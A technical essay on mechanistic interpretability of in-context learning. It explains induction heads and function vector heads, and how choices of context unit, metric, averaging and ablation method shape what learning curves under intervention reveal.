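# Reading mechanisms from how in-context learning curves change under intervention

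## Background: learning curves, attention heads and interventions

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions usually improve as the prompt supplies more examples or text. To find out which parts of a model are responsible, researchers disable a part and measure how much worse the predictions become. Most measure this at a single prompt length. Repeating the measurement at many lengths gives a curve, and the way that curve flattens, tilts or shifts may provide information that a single measurement doesn't, including whether other parts of the model can take over the disabled part's function.

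### From a few-shot prompt to a learning curve

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, wet:", a model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "dry", even though no instruction names the task. Given "wet:" alone, the same model might continue with a definition. Each example, meaning an input with its answer, is one shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) used the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot for prompts with no examples, one example, or as many as fit in the context window, which was usually 10 to 100 for the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3.

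They also plotted the results. One of their tasks was to remove random symbols from a word, and accuracy on it climbed with the number of examples in the prompt, more steeply for larger models. They called these plots in-context learning curves. A learning curve in this sense shows performance against the amount of context, and the weights stay the same from its first point to its last. (A plot of performance against training steps is a training curve.)

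Many learning curves are roughly S-shaped. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a persona would answer yes-or-no questions. The probability of an answer matching the persona changed slowly at first, then quickly around one half, and then levelled off. Other curves rise and then fall. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance peaked and then declined as examples accumulated, and past 900 examples it dropped sharply even in the larger models. A flat or falling stretch in a damaged model's curve is therefore hard to interpret without the intact model's curve for comparison.

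The context can also be ordinary text with no worked examples. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss at different positions in a text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Later tokens have lower loss. They summarized this as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which settled at roughly 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in models of very different sizes. This summary is convenient but uses only two points on the curve.

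### Residual stream, attention heads and logits

The models in these studies are transformers. For each token position, a transformer passes a long vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

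Attention heads are the units that move information between positions. Each layer has many of them, they run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. At position $i$ a head's output is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The fixed matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. The weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, determine where it copies from. To get those weights, the head computes a query vector at position $i$ and a key vector at every position up to $i$, and gives more weight to the positions whose keys match the query. Most transformers also have multilayer perceptrons, blocks that process each position on its own.

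Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change one head's term and let everything else run. But all later components read the altered sum, so their outputs can change too.

### Induction heads

An induction head deals with the simplest regularity a prompt can have, which is repetition. Suppose that a text contains token A followed by token B and, some way further on, A again. The head makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a small model with two attention layers and no perceptrons. It takes a pair of heads:

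1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of B puts its attention one place back, on A, and adds a copy of that information to B's residual stream. The stream at B now records that A came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head's keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote. The key at B therefore encodes A, and it matches the query. Attention lands on B, the token after the first A.
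4. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the current position, which raises the logit of B.

A model needs two layers for this because of the first step. An attention score depends only on the streams at the two positions, so a head cannot use the token before B unless a head in an earlier layer has written that token into B's stream. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change.

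They also removed heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning, as measured by comparing the 50th and 500th tokens. They had no such test for their large models. The mechanism becomes more complicated in larger networks, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, holds that the principle of retrieving tokens by matching repeated subsequences stays the same. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen2.5 models sequences of random tokens with patterns nested inside patterns, and set the output of every induction head to zero. The performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above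 chance, so something else in it could still predict part of the sequence.

In another experiment, they disabled a single head that attends one token back in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it nearly lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context, even though its own weights were unchanged. An intervention can therefore change performance by depriving an intact component of its input.

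### Function vector heads

Literal copying cannot complete the antonym prompt, because "dry" does not appear in it. The examples show what the task is. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of that task, which one can extract and use elsewhere.

Their procedure started with ordinary few-shot prompts for a task, from which they computed each head's average output at the last token. They then ran the model on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the highest scores across tasks. The sum of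 those heads' average outputs on one task is the function vector for that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t} ,$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ a head's average output on task $t$.

Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples often makes the model perform the task. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so these figures are closer to the share of ten-example ability recovered than to plain accuracy. The antonym vector also worked in running prose. After a phrase of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x in 55.2% of cases, against 1.5% without the vector.

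Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it sets off computations in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer itself. The vector also carries more information than a list of likely output words. A vector built to favour the same top 100 words as the antonym vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

There is a little evidence on how the vector depends on the number of shots, which matters for learning curves. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026), function vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pointed in increasingly similar directions as the prompt went from four examples to ten. The representation seems to settle as examples accumulate, although a stable direction does not guarantee a stable score. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*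 (2025), effective vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. How the model assembles the representation is less clear than the induction mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found a circuit that does it in a large language model.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ranked the heads of 12 models by induction score and by function vector score, then compared the top 2% on each. The two groups did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But function vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and many had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Disabling one group without checking the other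 therefore risks disabling some heads of both kinds.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. If the model gets worse, it was using that component, at least on those prompts. Different replacements can give different results for the same head.

Patching replaces a component's activation with the same component's activation on another chosen prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and tracking the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" shows which components carry information about the landmark. Unlike ablation, this comparison excludes components that would do the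 same for either prompt. Todd and colleagues used this kind of patching to search for function vector heads, copying activations from good prompts into shuffled ones.

### What one score leaves open

Suppose an ablation removes much of a model's accuracy at ten shots. This loss at one fixed amount of context is an endpoint drop, and learning curves with different shapes can produce exactly the same drop. The ablated model may have stopped improving after a few examples, at a level the intact model goes on to pass. It may still be improving, but gaining less from each example. Or it may have stayed near its starting level for longer and then begun to improve at about the normal pace.

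The first shape is a plateau, where the curve stops rising below the intact model's ceiling. The second is a slower rise, and the third is a delayed start. Adding more in-context examples would distinguish them. At forty shots, a curve that has plateaued is at the same level as at ten, one with a slower rise is still approaching the intact model's curve, and one with a delayed start may already have reached it.

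The shapes suggest different things about what remains in the model. If performance levels off early, the remaining components may be unable to do the whole job however many examples they get. If the curve keeps rising, something still learns from the examples. This may be a backup circuit, a set of components that can do a disabled component's job, so that disabling only that component can understate its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. In their example, certain heads supply the name "Mary" in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and when a researcher ablates one of these heads, others begin to supply the name. The replacement is usually partial. They cite a figure of about 70% from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study in which knocking out one attention layer made another increase its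 effect.

The observation behind this idea is called self-repair, in which later components partly offset an ablation within the same forward pass (a single run of the model over the prompt). In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so other components have made up 0.3. Self-repair does not prove that there is a spare circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of it comes from components that always push against the signal in proportion to its strength, so when the signal is removed, their opposition weakens without anything switching on. The paper's main evidence is from true-or-false questions without examples in the prompt, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to learning curves.

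### How much of the curve researchers have measured

Inferring a mechanism from the shape of a learning curve requires combining separate studies and is not an established method. Most of the relevant experiments cover very little of the curve. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy only with ten examples. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports its head ablations at ten shots, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses one fixed shot count for each task. Some published plots look like learning curves but vary something other than the amount of context. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the ability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recall a list in order falls as more heads are ablated, to 0.28 with 50 induction heads ablated, compared with 0.90 with 50 random heads ablated.

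Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They ablated 9% of the heads in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class and plotted the increase in loss at each position over 4,096 tokens of text. This is a deficit curve, a plot of the performance lost at each amount of context. When they ablated function vector heads, the deficit appeared early and then stayed roughly level, so the damaged models kept gaining from further text about as fast as the intact ones. When they ablated induction heads, the deficit kept growing, so further text helped the damaged models less than the intact ones. A score at one position would not show this difference, though the result concerns loss on running text, not accuracy on few-shot tasks.

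Bigelow and colleagues measured whole learning curves under intervention for few-shot prompts with up to 128 examples. They used steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, and the curve moved left or right depending on the vector's strength. This shows that a curve can shift sideways, but not that removing a component would shift it, since steering leaves every attention head in place.

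## Choosing the curve: what counts as context and as performance

Before disabling anything, a researcher has to choose what to count on the learning curve's horizontal axis and what to measure on its vertical axis. The choice can reverse a conclusion. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in 12 models, function vector heads mattered more by one measure of the damage, and induction heads mattered more by the other.

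### Four ways to count context

Token position in running text is the most general unit of context, because it works with any document and doesn't require a specially designed task. Olsson and colleagues chose it for its generality, but noted that it can't isolate a particular behaviour, because the average loss at position 400 covers repeated names, word endings and much else. They measured the rate of improvement on a logarithmic axis, where going from 50 to 100 tokens counts as much as going from 250 to 500. On an ordinary axis the same curve seems to flatten much earlier, so a claim that a curve flattened means little unless the axis is given.

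Measuring context by the number of examples, or shots, isolates one task. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) added examples to prompts one at a time, up to 20, and most of the improvement came within the first eight. Measuring only at zero, ten and twenty shots would not show how performance changed over those first eight examples.

In a reward task, the model repeatedly chooses between options and the prompt lists what each choice earned, so context is measured in past trials. The model's own choices determine what evidence it gets, so an ablated model that chooses badly at first may collect a less informative history. Its curve may then rise slowly even if it learns from evidence as well as it did before ablation. Giving the ablated and intact models the same recorded history removes this problem.

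The last unit is the number of times a pattern has recurred, as in the random-token sequences on which Saanum and colleagues compared performance with chance. General knowledge of language helps little with random tokens, and the researcher knows exactly how much evidence the prompt contains.

### Amount of context and distance back

Adding context usually moves the earliest examples further from the question. The first example in a forty-shot prompt is much further away than the first in a ten-shot prompt. If an ablation leaves a model able to use only the nearest few examples, its curve will level off, and this plateau may look just like one caused by a limit on what the remaining components can learn.

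*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* isolated distance by keeping the amount of context fixed. Each 501-token prompt in its main experiment listed 500 common English words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. The study plotted the probability of each listed word as the next token against its lag, meaning its distance from the first occurrence of the repeated word. An induction head should make the word at lag +1, which came straight after that first occurrence, more likely. Averaging over 5,000 random orders cancelled out associations between words such as "blue" and "sky".

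In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the word at lag +1 had a probability of 0.071. Ablating 30 induction heads lowered this to 0.002, while ablating 30 random heads lowered it to 0.022. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, ablating 100 induction heads lowered the probability from about 0.04 to 0.014, but ablating 100 random heads raised it to 0.069. The study suggests that some of the other heads normally work against this kind of retrieval.

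These results show that induction heads help retrieve a word from about 250 tokens back, but they don't show how performance would grow if the list appeared a second or third time. Ablations in this study also tended to raise the probability of words near the end of the list, so disabling heads can change how far back a model retrieves words from. A few-shot experiment can control for distance by keeping the prompt length constant and filling the unused places with unrelated text. The filler may itself reduce performance, so the intact model should be tested on the same prompts.

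### Accuracy, log-odds and loss

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't reflect changes that leave the top answer the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a score that rises smoothly with model size turns into a sudden jump if a benchmark reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. The same can happen as shots are added to the context. If each shot makes the right answer slightly more probable relative to the leading wrong answer, accuracy on that question stays at zero until the right answer becomes the more probable of the two, then jumps to one.

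A threshold in the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that some sharp transitions during training also appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting points and found that the models' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. Both findings concern training rather than in-context learning, but they are a reason to check a jump on a continuous scale before dismissing it as an effect of the threshold.

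Log-odds are such a scale:

$$z = \log \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}} .$$

Bigelow and colleagues could compute the log-odds directly because their persona questions had only two answers, "Yes" and "No". They found that the evidence from examples and the effect of steering add up in log-odds, even though probability follows an S-shaped curve as the number of shots increases. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of their statements and "No" for the other half, so a general drift towards "Yes" could not be mistaken for learning.

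Loss is also continuous, but it doesn't change evenly with log-odds. With two possible answers, it equals $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the correct answer. Raising $z$ by one lowers the loss by about one while the model is confidently wrong, but barely changes it once the model is confidently right.

Suppose that an intact model starts at log-odds of −4 and gains 1 with each shot, and that an ablation subtracts 2 at every shot count. The damage looks quite different on the three scales:

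| Shots | Log-odds, intact | Log-odds, ablated | Probability lost | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The deficit is constant in log-odds, and two extra shots always make up for it. In probability, it grows until about five shots and then shrinks, and in loss it shrinks from the start. A researcher who saw only the probability or loss column might conclude that another component had taken over the lost function, but the apparent recovery comes entirely from the choice of scale.

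Floors and ceilings distort a curve because a real difference has no room to appear near the lowest or highest possible score. If an ablated model answers a two-choice question at 50%, its accuracy can't show whether a second ablation would remove anything more. If the intact model is at 99% from the fourth shot, an ablated model at 98% may have lost much of its margin. Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours that their model was unlikely to show at first but that they expected it to show almost 100% of the time within 128 examples, so both ends of the curve were visible.

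Accuracy can also combine two kinds of learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) draws on earlier work by Pan and colleagues to separate recognizing which labels are possible from learning which label goes with which input. In a task with four equally common labels, a model can raise its accuracy from near zero to 25% just by learning what the labels are. The total probability of all four labels captures this learning, which the log-odds of the right label against a wrong one leave out.

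Accuracy can also reflect copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested models with five-shot prompts on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples anyway. Leaving out examples that shared the right answer lowered the accuracy of the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model from 20.6% to 15.1%.

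This problem gets worse as the number of examples increases. With four equally common labels, the correct one appears among the examples in 25% of one-shot prompts, 76% of five-shot prompts and 94% of ten-shot prompts. Accuracy could rise for that reason alone. In that case, ablating induction heads might flatten the curve without affecting the model's ability to work out the task.

### The in-context learning score

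Olsson and colleagues called their comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens the in-context learning score. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so token 500 is near the end, and by token 50 a text has usually revealed its language and type. Written so that a higher value means more in-context learning, the score is

$$S = L(50) - L(500),$$

where $L(n)$ is the average loss at position $n$. If an ablation raises the loss at position $n$ by $D(n)$, the score changes by $D(50) - D(500)$.

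The score depends only on the losses at tokens 50 and 500, so a loss that falls steadily between them can give the same score as one that falls quickly to token 100 and then stops. If an intervention raises the loss equally at both positions, the score doesn't change. A level deficit like the one Kapl and colleagues found for function vector heads would therefore barely change the score, provided the deficit had fully developed by token 50.

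The score has the same weakness in comparisons of model size. Large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. After that, the loss fell by a similar amount in all of them, so the score is roughly constant at 0.4 nats from a two-layer model up to one with 13 billion parameters. Taken alone, it would suggest that large models learn no more from context than small ones. Olsson and colleagues add that a reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so equal scores need not mean equal ability.

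In their small attention-only models, ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the score. They were surprised that damage could appear to improve in-context learning. They suggested that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model has to rely on the earlier text for more tokens, and the difference between early and late losses grows.

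For example, suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and an ablation raises these to 3.5 and 2.9. The score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the model has become worse at both positions. A plot of the two curves would show the higher loss at both positions.

The score also depends on which tokens it covers. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Its average on the 34 few-shot tasks was close to the ordinary model's (19.5% against 20.6%), yet its in-context learning score seemed to get worse over training, while the ordinary model's improved suddenly.

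The researchers then recomputed the score using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. On ordinary text, the score mostly reflects copying, so its response to induction heads is unsurprising.

### One set of ablations, two scores

Yin and Steinhardt call Olsson and colleagues' score the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot learning, and they measured both. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they ablated 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with those with either the highest induction scores or the highest function vector scores, and compared the results with ablations of random heads. They used mean ablation, which replaces each ablated head's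 output with its average over the task prompts.

They measured few-shot accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. None of these tasks were among the 26 they had used to find the function vector heads. They measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

Ablating function vector heads reduced ten-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, in line with earlier work such as Crosbie and Shutova's. But some heads rank high on both scores, and the two ablated sets overlapped more as the number of ablated heads grew.

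Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with exclusions. When ablating induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when ablating function vector heads, they spared the top 2% by induction score. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now affected accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. They concluded that much of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that do both jobs.

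By contrast, in models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads with the same exclusions changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than a random one.

Yin and Steinhardt infer that the two metrics capture different phenomena. That seems right, but their comparison changes several things at once. Ten-shot accuracy is measured on short tasks, while the token-loss difference is measured on ordinary documents, where copying is often useful. Ten-shot accuracy is also a level of performance, whereas the token-loss difference is an improvement between two points in the context. Damage that is the same at every amount of context therefore lowers ten-shot accuracy but cancels out of the token-loss difference.

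Yin and Steinhardt plot accuracy against the percentage of heads ablated, not the number of examples. Their random ablations control for some general damage, but not for damage that is specific to ablating function vector heads and already present before the first example. Also testing the ablated models at zero, one, two and five shots would show how much of the lost accuracy came from reduced learning.

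### How averaging changes a shape

Most published learning curves are averages over many prompts, and an average can have a shape that no single prompt has. Suppose that ten prompts each go from wrong to right in one step, one of them after the first shot, another after the second, and so on up to the tenth. Mean accuracy then climbs by a steady 10 percentage points per shot. More generally, if prompt $i$ turns right at shot $k_i$ and stays right, the mean accuracy over $N$ prompts is

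$$\bar a(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[k_i \le n],$$

which is the share of prompts that have turned right by shot $n$. The slope of this curve depends on how spread out the turning points are. It contains no information about how quickly performance improves on any one prompt.

An ablation can change the spread of turning points across prompts, which can look like a change in learning. If the turning points are scattered over 20 shots instead of 10, the mean rises more slowly, even though every prompt still improves in a single step. If 40% of prompts never turn right, the mean plateaus at 60%, even though the rest do as well as before. Mixing easy and hard items can also make the mean misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when performance on easy items stagnates or declines while hard items improve, the aggregate can look flat and then suddenly rise.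 That pattern could easily be mistaken for a delayed start.

*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning about this problem from the psychologist Estes, who noted that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same mean curve. For example, if people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their group curve is gradual. In the group curve from *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, bees appeared to need at least three trials to reach their best performance. Yet most of the bees that responded at all did so after a single pairing of signal and reward. The group curve combined how many bees never responded, when the others started, and how consistently they responded afterwards.

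Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from people practising cognitive tasks. Averages of these curves tend to follow a single smooth power law, but several power laws joined end to end described the individual curves significantly better.

Averaging can hide abrupt changes in language models too. *ICLR* (2025) used prompts that trace paths through a graph, and found that accuracy jumps abruptly at a context size that depends on the size of the graph. Averaging over graphs of different sizes would turn these jumps into a slope. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern over training steps. The loss on a single token typically stays level, drops over a short interval and levels off again. Many such drops at different times add up to a smooth overall curve. This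 result is about training, so it is only an analogy for in-context learning curves.

### What to record

A few-shot experiment should measure performance at zero shots, at most of the counts up to about eight, and at several larger counts well past the point where the intact model levels off. It is best to build each prompt by adding one example to the previous prompt, as *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* did, so that neighbouring points on the curve differ only by that example. The choice of example matters most at the start. In that study, a single example could raise performance well above the zero-shot level or lower it well below. The intact and ablated models should therefore see the same prompts.

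For every prompt and context size, the researcher should save the log-odds of the right answer against a fixed set of wrong answers, along with the total probability of all permitted answers. It also helps to record whether the right answer already appears in the prompt, and how far back. With running text, the researcher can have the model predict the same token repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding text. The curve then follows one token instead of comparing the tokens at position 50 with different tokens at position 500.

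Per-prompt results are worth saving because they can't be recovered from an average. They also make it possible to average the log-odds directly, which gives a different result from averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds. If the right answer has a probability of 0.5 on one two-choice question and 0.999 on another, the mean probability is 0.75, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.1, but the mean of the two log-odds is 3.5. Accuracy is worth saving too, since log-odds can keep rising long after the model's answers have stopped changing.

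## Choosing the intervention and its controls

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, which can do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradict the information from other components.

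They illustrate this with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. But if the replacement is the component's value on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can also vary with the amount of context, in which case the replacement alone can flatten or tilt the learning curve.

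### What to put in place of a head's output

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including any part that is the same for every prompt and that later layers need to work normally. If that shared part grows with the number of examples, zeroing it does more harm at fifty shots than at two, regardless of what the head contributes to learning. Li and Janson exclude the first token from ablation because it is the same in every prompt and heads often attend to it when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal.

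Mean ablation removes what differs between prompts and keeps what the averaged prompts have in common. Yin and Steinhardt chose it to avoid abnormal activations, though their findings also held when they used zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head. If the averaged prompts all come from one task, a function vector head's average output represents that task, so ablating the head this way supplies the task to the model. The ablated curve could then start above the intact one at zero shots. Averaging over prompts from many tasks avoids this.

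Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The head does produce such values, but they may point to the wrong task. A value from a two-shot prompt about capital cities might barely affect the model's answer to an antonym prompt, while one from a fifty-shot prompt could push the answer strongly towards capitals. The deficit would then grow with the number of shots partly because the misleading signal grows.

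Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the replacement value. If a learning curve still flattens under optimal ablation, the replacement value is less likely to be the cause. But the search for the best constant can find one that encodes the task, so it too needs prompts from many tasks.

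### Patching from a contrasting prompt

Patching removes only what differs between two prompts, so its effect depends on which contrasting prompt is used. If the contrasting prompt has the same examples with the wrong answers, the patched head keeps its information about the format, the possible answers and the number of examples.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of making the contrasting prompt. One adds random noise to the key tokens, and the other swaps them for similar tokens, such as one landmark for another. In GPT-2 small, the heads that output the recipient's name normally gave that name 0.58 of their attention. Noise made them split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, whereas a swap preserved the usual pattern with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible,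 and measuring the difference between two logits instead of a probability. Their experiments copied activations from the normal prompt into the altered one. A deficit curve requires copying in the opposite direction, which they left for future work.

The choice of tokens to swap also affects which heads are found. Changing the second mention of the giver's name failed to reveal most of the three heads that output the answer. After changing the two names at their first mentions instead, almost every method found all three. In a few-shot prompt, changing the answers could also reveal different heads from changing the inputs.

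Shuffling the answers can distort the curve because it corrupts a larger share of the examples as the prompt gets longer. A random shuffle of distinct answers leaves one example with its own answer on average, however many examples there are. That is the only example at one shot, half of the examples at two and a tenth at ten. The patch therefore can't remove any evidence at one shot but can remove a great deal at ten, so the deficit can grow even if the head's role stays the same. Taking wrong answers from outside the prompt avoids this problem.

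The two prompts also have to line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limited its patching to changes that preserve the number of tokens. Matching lengths becomes harder with more examples. If each swapped answer has a 95% chance of keeping its length, all the answers will match in about 60% of ten-shot pairs but only 8% of fifty-shot pairs. Discarding the mismatched pairs would leave different kinds of prompts at different points on the curve, so it is better to choose answers of equal length from the start.

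### Interfering with one route through a head

A head affects both where later heads attend and what they copy. Olsson and colleagues separated these effects in their small models with pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the intact model and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved weights imposed on all heads. Later heads attended exactly as before, but what they copied no longer included the ablated head's contribution.

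Ablating a head while fixing attention weights at values saved from the intact model would hide most of the importance of a previous-token head, which mainly affects where the induction head attends. It also prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere. The saved weights already reflect everything the intact model has learned from the examples. If they become more accurate with each shot, they help the ablated model more at fifty shots than at two, so the deficit may shrink even if the remaining components don't compensate. Comparing this learning curve with one from a full ablation, where attention is recomputed, would show how much of the deficit comes from misdirected attention.

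Attention knockout leaves a head running but stops it from attending to chosen tokens. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and blocked attention from each token to those that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, this usually reduced accuracy about as much as mean ablation did. It reduced accuracy more in InternLM2-20B, where accuracy on recognizing repeated letters with ten examples fell from 88.1% to 72.5% when they ablated 3% of heads, but to 61.2% when they blocked only this attention pattern.

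They take this as a sign that the heads depend on that pattern. But spoofing could also explain it, because blocking some tokens shifts attention to others, and the head then copies irrelevant content. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* avoided this side effect by leaving the attention weights alone and zeroing the vector they produce. Knockout also blocks little or nothing at zero shots and more with each added example, so its curve will tend to start near the intact model's and move away from it.

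Causal scrubbing tests a whole account of a mechanism. Researchers specify which paths through the model should matter, replace the activations on all other paths with activations from an unrelated text, and measure how much of the performance remains. They have applied it to the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model, on tokens where copying is often useful. When all of the induction heads' input came from another text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213.

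Ablating the previous-token head need not cut off everything an induction head uses. Restricting only the keys to what the previous-token head supplies, as in the standard account of induction, preserved 79% of the induction heads' benefit. Restricting only the queries to the tokens themselves preserved 51%, and restricting only the values in the same way preserved 90%. All three restrictions together preserved just 35%. A fuller account, which let the keys and queries draw on the last three tokens and allowed for earlier heads that attend to copies of the current token, preserved 86%. Scrubbing the same paths at several amounts of context would show whether the extra paths matter more early or late in the curve.

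### Position-matched averages

Suppose that a head's output after $n$ examples of prompt $x$ is

$$a_n(x) = m_n + s_n(x),$$

where $m_n$ is its average over prompts and $s_n(x)$ is what is specific to this prompt. Replacing the output with a fixed value $c$ changes it by

$$c - a_n(x) = (c - m_n) - s_n(x).$$

The last term removes the prompt-specific information. The term in brackets is a side effect that varies with $n$ whenever the head's average output does.

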